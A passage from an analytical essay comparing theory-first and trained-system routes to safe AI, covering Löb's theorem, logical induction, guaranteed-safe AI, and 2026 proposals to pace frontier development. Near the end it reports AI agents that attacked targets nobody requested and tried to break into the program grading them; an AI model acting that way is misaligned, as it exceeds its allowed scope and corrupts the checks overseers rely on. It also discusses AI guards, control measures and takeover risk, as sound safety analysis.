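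4. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A needs a further principle: if *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
5. A can't prove this principle in *T*, except for actions that it can already prove safe without B's help.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". Löb showed that

if *T* proves (□*φ* → *φ*), then *T* proves *φ*.

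If A could prove the principle for every statement, *T* would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *T* is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

B may still be safe, but A's own standard does not allow A to build it. This problem also affects the Gödel machine, because a rewrite may include a new proof searcher whose later conclusions the old one has to rely on.

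One way out is to give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, but after a hundred generations the last agent can't approve any successor. A hundred is far fewer than the billion modifications in Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating failures. Each agent also reasons with weaker assumptions than its parent, although self-improvement is supposed to make agents stronger.

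Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented a method that replaces the fixed number of levels with an unspecified one, so that parent and child can have the same design. They concluded that such techniques can avoid the obstacle but only partly resolve the puzzle behind it. The question of how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself remained open.

A simpler way around the problem is to freeze the part of the system that checks proofs and let everything else change, much as Lenat eventually protected some of Eurisko's code from modification. The system then never has to judge a new way of reasoning, but it can't adopt a better one. This may be acceptable if the AI only needs to do a limited job.

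Some people also doubted that the research was needed, because an AI clever enough to redesign itself could presumably solve the problem too. Supporters answered that a system might become good at improving itself before it became good at judging which improvements were safe. That seems plausible, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a modest example, since it rewrites its own code without any proof. But the example also shows that the obstacle is far from present practice, because the obstacle stops only agents that require proof, and nobody builds such agents.

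### What logical induction added

People trust their own future reasoning without proving it sound. They think it is very likely to be right, and more likely the longer they study a question. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a way for a program to do something similar by treating its beliefs as prices in a market.

A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the program prices a share at 50 cents, it gives the statement a probability of 50%. Imaginary traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow, reliable process proves one theorem after another. The program counts as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

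Many good habits of thought follow from this rule. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, gaining 20 cents each time. The rule forbids such profits, so every price must eventually settle. Similarly, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, unless there is a quick way to work the digit out.

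Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program is possible by describing one. Each day it combines more trading strategies into a single firm, then looks for prices at which the firm makes almost no profit.

Logical inductors are relevant to the Löbian obstacle because they can have beliefs about their own beliefs. A logical inductor learns to predict its own prices and comes to trust its future prices more than its current ones, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in its own reasoning among the program's properties. The inductor needs only high probability, whereas proof in *T* requires certainty and so runs into the obstacle.

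This self-trust is still far from what a safe successor requires. It covers the same reasoner at a later date, whereas a self-improving AI has to judge a program with a different design. A logical inductor also has no goals and takes no actions. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The time a logical inductor needs is a more serious limit than it may sound, because most of its good properties hold only eventually. It can be completely certain of something absurd on a particular day and still satisfy the definition, as long as it corrects the mistake later. No program can compute in general how long that correction will take. Suppose you had a formula that gave, for every provable statement and every level of confidence, a date after which the price must stay at or above that level. The price of an unprovable statement may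 touch one dollar for a while, but it finally settles somewhere lower, so it would be too low after one of its dates and you would know that no proof existed. But no program can tell which statements have proofs, so there can't be such a formula. The eventual guarantees are therefore little comfort for an AI that gets only one chance, since it may have to act before they take effect.

### MIRI changes course

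MIRI spent much of the 2010s on problems like these. In 2018 it announced that it had also begun new lines of research the year before and would keep most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported slow progress. Soares judged that the new directions had largely failed, in the sense that MIRI no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. The team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

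MIRI had not decided that the theory was impossible. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people can in principle understand intelligence. Claims that some natural phenomenon lies beyond science have usually failed, as vitalism did in biology. The same human brain can chip a handaxe or design a reactor, which suggests that common principles underlie both. Researchers have also solved some problems that once looked purely philosophical, such as how to define exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

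These are good reasons to expect a theory someday, but they give no basis for estimating when. According to the essay, humanity is nowhere near one, and a model like ChatGPT may have no short description at all. The question is presented as important mainly for what people should do after they stop the race to build superintelligence. So MIRI's case for the principled route now depends on governments first stopping that race to allow time for the research.

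### Whether the theory can come first

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with the Singularity Institute, thought it was wrong to put theory before experiments. In a 2010 blog post, he called the institute's main argument the "Scary Idea". He expected a good theory of AI and its ethics to emerge from experiments with early, limited systems, and doubted that anyone could work it out beforehand.

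The record mostly supports him on how people come to understand AI. Nobody predicted that a small network would add by rotating around a circle; researchers discovered this by analyzing one that had already learned to add. Defenders of theory can point to work done without powerful AI, such as the exact account of simplicity or logical induction. But those results describe ideal reasoners, and people have learned little from them about the systems that companies actually train.

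Goertzel's plan needs early systems whose failures people can survive and learn from. Engineers learned much about bridges this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Yudkowsky's reply to Goertzel depends on premise 4, since a takeoff might leave no one to learn from the failure. If AI improves gradually, Goertzel's method has more time to work.

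Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised different doubts in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He imagined that the institute had built an AI with a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has tested them. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer scientist, on cryptography, where published proofs of security often turn out to contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of "secure". The random dictator case involved the same kind of error, which went unnoticed until Cederborg, an outsider, discovered it.

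Karnofsky objected to relying on an argument without experiments. Yudkowsky's reply to Fox and Sotala, that the institute had never aimed at perfect safety, doesn't answer that objection. The principled route doesn't forbid experiments, however. CEV itself was supposed to stop and call a programmer when its predictions became chaotic.

Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way and help people study safety before anyone built an agent. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument too vague to refute the idea of tool AI. Language models did arrive first as something close to tools, as Karnofsky had guessed,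 but companies soon turned them into agents.

He had foreseen that somebody might do this to get ahead of rivals, and added that such people wouldn't bother with a theory of Friendliness because it would slow them down. This is a strong objection to the comparative claim, because a theory reduces the risk only if the people who build the first dangerous system use it.

Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or make little sense for real AI. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He was right that the institute's mathematics would play almost no part in how companies built AI, but he seems to have been wrong about the distinction, because laboratories now devote a great deal of effort to whether their models pursue the intended goals.

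### Guarantees that hold relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have proposed a version of the principled route that asks for less theory. A "guaranteed safe" AI comes with a number that limits how likely it is to do harm. Three components produce the number:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
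- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the AI will always meet the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate of that limit which improves with more computing is weaker still.

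The definition applies to a whole system, made up of an AI and other parts, so the AI could be a trained network whose thinking nobody understands. The specification is also less ambitious than CEV, because it has to rule out unacceptable effects but needn't describe the best possible future. Even so, "never harm a person" requires formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite some theoretical proposals and suggest using several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

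They think that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Conditions may also change after a test. They write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Even if conditions stay the same, the inference is weak, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

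Critics of formal verification reply that a proof has the same weakness, because it applies only to a model of the world. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The real chance of harm could then be about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proven bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't dispute that the guarantee is relative to the model. They want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err towards allowing for more outcomes than could really happen. They would also use many models together so that the guarantee doesn't depend on any one of them. These measures help when people know roughly what they are unsure about. But if the model allows for too many outcomes, almost no useful action can be shown to be safe, and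 no set of models includes a danger that nobody has thought of.

The objection is therefore much stronger in some domains than in others. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids, so a proof about a grid controller could be very valuable. Dalrymple designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began by funding the mathematics and software for writing world models, along with trial applications in areas such as energy. No general-purpose AI is known to have a guarantee of the kind that he and his colleagues define.

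Bengio, who became the programme's scientific director in 2024, has proposed a related design called Scientist AI. In a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues described a system with no goals of its own, which would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with honest probabilities. It is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, but with much more attention to uncertainty. It could act as a guard that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The paper was a research plan and did not report a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the design.

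Such a guard needs a risk threshold, and even a low one lets failures accumulate. If it permits any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, an agent that takes a billion actions could take up to a thousand harmful ones on average, even if every estimate is correct. The guard would have to be far stricter about irreversible actions, but their risks are often the hardest to estimate because there are few past cases to learn from.

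## Comparing the two routes

A theory of safe AI helps only if people finish it and build a working system from it before somebody else builds a dangerous one without it. Let *f* be the chance that the principled route gets there first. As before, *q* is the chance of a bad outcome if it does, and *h* is the chance of a bad outcome if the heuristic route wins instead. Then

chance of a good outcome = *f*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*)

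which rearranges to

chance of a good outcome = (1 − *h*) + *f*(*h* − *q*)

Without a theory, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − *h*. A theory adds its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk. For example, if *h* is 60%, *q* is 20% and *f* is 5%, the theory raises the total from 40% to only 42%. Making heuristic systems slightly safer, so that *h* falls to 55%, would raise the total to almost 47%.

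### One disputed number

Fox and Sotala offered a simpler version of this sum, using made-up figures of 10% for the theory and 40% × 40% = 16% for stopgap measures. If *s* is how safe a working stopgap makes a heuristic system, the stopgap is worth 0.4 × *s*, and the two strategies break even when *s* is 25%.

Neither product includes what happens when the effort fails. If theorists don't finish first, they still have to live with whatever AI others build, and a stopgap might protect them from it. Fox and Sotala wanted people to develop both in parallel. If the two efforts don't compete for people or money, the theory succeeds 10% of the time and the stopgap could still work in the remaining 90%, so the total chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4 × *s*.

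| Safety of a working stopgap (*s*) | Stopgap alone | Theory alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 40% | 16% | 10% | 24.4% |

Yudkowsky replied to Fox and Sotala that the real "doom probability is not 60% but ~1". This puts *s* near zero, in the top row of the table, where only the theory helps. The disagreement over *s* alone could have led the two sides to opposite recommendations, even if they had agreed on every other figure.

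Fox and Sotala had a reason to distrust such an extreme estimate, because they thought that when someone intuitively estimates 99%, the real figure is more like 70%. A 70% chance of disaster makes *s* 30%, so the stopgap is worth 12% and narrowly beats the theory. If the 99% is accurate, the stopgap is worth 0.4%. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the accumulating-failure argument, which fits trained systems poorly, so it gives little support to an *s* near zero. But *s* could still be very low for other reasons, for example if the systems' good conduct stops keeping up with their ability.

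The same distrust should apply to the theory. Fox and Sotala assumed it was completely safe for the sake of the comparison, though they doubted that complete safety is possible. If a finished theory is really 70% safe, its overall chance of a safe outcome is 7%, and the stopgap matches it by being 17.5% safe. If Karnofsky was right that even a carefully checked design has a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, the theory's overall chance falls below 1%, and a stopgap that was only 2.5% safe would match it.

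One participant in the discussion found it plausible that no set of defences could make a system with badly designed goals safe enough to build, but wasn't convinced that good design would be enough either. If *h* and *q* are both very high, the choice of route hardly matters, and it makes sense to build neither for now.

Some work also helps on both routes. Fox and Sotala thought that even a provably friendly design would need the same protections as a heuristic one, so better protections would lower *q* as well as *h*.

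### What decides the race

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that the principled route would lose. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he pointed out that one small group was attempting a harder version of the problem than its rivals, using fewer of the available methods. He also expected people to miss important things if they tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI.

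Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that there is no point in a faster plan if it leads to a bad outcome. This is compatible with Legg's point, because Legg was talking about *f* and Nesov about *h*. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness isn't an extra task on top of building an AI, and wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI". A later, more hopeful commenter suggested that if one team finished a theory while another finished a capable system, people might be able to combine the two. *f* would then matter less, but this requires the sort of addition to an existing system that Yudkowsky considered so difficult.

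Wei Dai, whom Karnofsky had quoted on cryptography, also thought in 2011 that a team working on Friendly AI had poor odds of winning a race. He preferred to make people more intelligent first, through drugs or surgery, or by copying human brains into software and improving them there. He thought this was more likely to succeed and, if it went wrong, more likely to lead to a future that kept some human values.

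In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky had been more optimistic about the race, provided that AI was built while computers were still slow. He expected the intelligence needed to build an AI to fall gradually as computers got faster, until the most capable project could build one. But he thought faster computers wouldn't make it easier to work out a theory of Friendliness. While computers are slow, anyone clever enough to build an AI is therefore probably clever enough to make it Friendly, but this stops being true as computers get faster.

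Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the system, so a careless rival would save little work by leaving it out. But he argued that if computing power were no longer scarce, directed evolution would work as well as intelligent design or better. Building the AI would then take so little human effort that Friendliness would be most of the work, and any project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive such a race between ten leading projects, but not between a hundred.

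More projects make it more likely that at least one will skip the safety work. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred. The present race resembles the one he feared, because training a neural network is a search that relies heavily on computing power. But the cost of training has kept the number of leading developers much closer to ten than a hundred.

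### Work that has to happen in order

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later argued that trial-and-error work is easier to divide among many people than work on a theory of stable self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's view, the theory depends on a long series of insights, each of which requires the one before, while people cobbling a system together can try many things at once. He argued that they also benefit more from computing power.

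Suppose the theory needs 30 years of such steps, however many people work on it, while the heuristic route needs 300 team-years of experiments that separate teams can share. Ten teams would finish in 30 years, at the same time as the theorists. In a richer world, twenty teams would finish in 15 years, while five teams would need 60. Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth was probably good for Friendly AI. Growth would also pay for more safety researchers, but most of the extra money for AI would go to people who weren't working on safety. He didn't recommend trying to slow the world economy, since one person's effect on it is tiny and many ways of slowing it are risky.

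A commenter objected that technological growth matters rather than economic growth, and that the two can move in opposite directions. A cold war between America and China, for example, would slow the economy while speeding up military research. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* makes the more basic objection that economic progress should make work in a field less parallel, and so favour projects that are hard to divide. This could happen if growth mostly gives each researcher better tools, which shorten every step in a chain of insights, instead of adding researchers.

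Safety research may not be especially sequential. One contributor to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* mentions an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim that it is. The experiments of Chen and colleagues are also evidence against the claim for one kind of safety work, since their AI researchers worked in parallel to correct trained models, but they were not developing a theory. Yudkowsky's argument may well be right about the principled route, which would make *f* smaller still, and wrong about efforts to lower *h*.

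### Which technology should come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed more generally that people should try to slow down technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up those that protect against it. This can be useful even if nobody can prevent a technology forever, because a danger is easier to survive if the protection arrives first. Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly recommended ways to make a controlled intelligence explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one.

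Powerful AI is hard to place under this rule because it could be either the danger or the protection. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that it should come before advanced nanotechnology, because success with AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the reverse. His argument is a reason to develop AI quickly, provided the AI is Friendly.

Bostrom also distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in its present condition. A step risk belongs to a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and people may be able to reduce it by preparing longer. Suppose building a superintelligence now has a 50% chance of ending well, and ten years of preparation would raise this to 60%. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of causing human extinction, waiting is better, with a 59% chance of a good outcome.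 If they have a 2% chance each year, waiting is slightly worse, with a 49% chance.

In 2019 the AI researcher Jeff Clune compared two ways to build general AI. In the first, which he called the manual path, researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time, then work out how to combine them. In the second, a search finds the network designs and learning methods and generates its own training tasks. Clune favoured the search as a research programme and thought it might well produce general AI first, but he judged it the more dangerous of the two. His judgement carries some weight because he advocates the method. However, the manual path differs from the principled route, since people can invent and combine components without any theory of the whole. Clune's judgement suggests that risk rises as people understand less of the design, but it leaves open how low the risk would be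 if they understood all of it.

### What trained systems have in their favour

*h* might also be lower than *q*. A network that has learned from human writing already contains a detailed model of what people want, while a system built from a theory would have to acquire one. Having this model doesn't make the network care about people, but its builders can try to train it to pursue what the model says people want.

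People can also study trained systems at each stage of their development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compared early alignment research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of 2023 had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone. He called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. On the principled route, researchers have no such intermediate systems to study until somebody builds one that follows the theory.

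A trained system might also pursue its goals less single-mindedly. Yudkowsky's extreme example was an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, have now proved it without doing anything like that. This is only mildly reassuring, because Yudkowsky's example was about a far more powerful agent whose only goal was the proof.

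The attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026 is evidence, however, that habits a system picks up in training can make it single-minded even though nobody wrote a goal into it. Agents from OpenAI attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their performance, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei described them as acting like "a fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic harm.

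An exact optimiser could still be worse than a less thorough one. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, searching a million options produced a worse result than searching a thousand. A system that perfectly follows a slightly wrong goal has the same weakness, while a less thorough system might stop at an option that people could accept.

Work on the theory could also speed up the heuristic route, which would lower *f*. At least one person working on decision theory mostly stopped because the work seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI.

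These points don't settle whether *q* is lower than *h*, because nobody has built a powerful system on the principled route. It seems reasonable to expect a correct theory to reduce risk, but the first theory people act on may well be wrong. The comparison also matters less in practice now, because trained systems are so far ahead that *f* is close to zero. The chance of a good outcome is therefore about 1 − *h*, whatever *q* is. People can improve that chance by making the heuristic route safer, or they can delay that route to give either kind of research more time.

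### The case for delay, and against it

In 2001, Yudkowsky firmly opposed trying to stop AI. He argued that computers would keep getting faster, so each year of delay would let less able people build an AI. If governments outlawed the research, the most advanced project would more likely belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about Friendliness. He also warned that people who can't accept any risk to human survival tend to choose badly. They may reject a plan with a 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of avoiding the danger entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, which is a total risk of about 86%.

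Shulman (2011) described the same tension between states. The philosopher David Chalmers had noted that humanity might choose to restrict or slow AI even if an intelligence explosion were possible. But a lead in AI might bring an overwhelming military advantage, so states have a reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had come to favour a halt, and in a book that year he and Soares called for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and monitor the most advanced computer chips. Controlling the chips answers one of his earlier objections, that a ban on research alone would leave faster computers available to anyone who ignored it, but it does not solve the problem of persuading rival states to join.

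AI companies began to discuss slowing down in 2026. In June, according to Scientific American, Anthropic floated the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about pacing the frontier. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* defines "pacing" as deliberately slowing the development of AI's capabilities, and describes whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate.

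Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is flawed mainly because no formal agreement required the AI companies to slow down.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed three steps in September. AI companies would give independent evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, much as banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

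Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them. He thought even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought an outside review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He also asked how anyone could verify that a design was truly Friendly and hadn't just copied the visible features of Friendliness. This is a real difficulty for evaluators judging whether a model is aligned, but it is less serious for those checking how fast a company is moving, because they can count its chips and see which models its researchers use.

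In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and safeguards that developers would have to demonstrate before passing each threshold. It complained that pausing training of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had done so without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that limits were "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

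OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity gives companies a single number to compare. But it is another way of expressing the loss, which can stay flat while a network changes its method. It also doesn't measure what a model later learns to do as an agent or what it aims for, so OpenAI was right to want other tests as well.

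On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

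### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, has estimated how long such measures would delay the automation of AI research and of office work generally. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

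| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
| At most 15% of computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | about a year before an intelligence explosion |

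A six-week postponement has so little effect because the company's research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait, also as an experiment. The estimates for waiting periods assume that a company applies the rule to every new AI model throughout a takeoff. They are medians from very wide ranges, so the contrast between days and a year is more trustworthy than any single figure.

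The cap would be a drastic change. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to improving capabilities and 4% to other research, including safety. Even with the cap, they think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that people should use it to negotiate something more durable.

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Chinese developers keep the gap that small partly by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven techniques and buying older training data cheaply. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind, partly because the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power. If American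 companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would also lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

Holding back a finished model doesn't slow the research behind it, though. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up only part of the American lead. These estimates are rough, and China seems closest to America in agentic coding, which matters most for building better AI. A lead of 13 or 14 months also wouldn't cover a complete two-year stop.

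Careful developers can lower the total risk of disaster by slowing down, provided they keep enough of their lead. Suppose they have an 80% chance of building human-level AI first, with a 30% risk of disaster if they do, and their rivals carry a 60% risk. The total risk is 36%. If slowing down cuts the careful developers' own risk to 20%, the total falls as long as their chance of winning stays above 60%. A longer delay that pushed their chance below 60% would raise the total risk, even though their own work was safer.

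Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America could slow down by itself without losing its lead. He therefore wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

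So far, frontier AI has kept advancing. Mowshowitz reports in his newsletters that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and that Google released a well-received model called Gemini Neon. He also reports, in *AI #197*, that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

The two routes need very different amounts of extra time. A year or two could be valuable for work on trained models, since researchers already have the systems and can run many experiments at once. It would do much less for the principled route, on which MIRI made slow progress for most of a decade. To give a theory a realistic chance of coming first, governments would probably have to hold back the heuristic route for decades, even as existing AI systems became cheaper to build.
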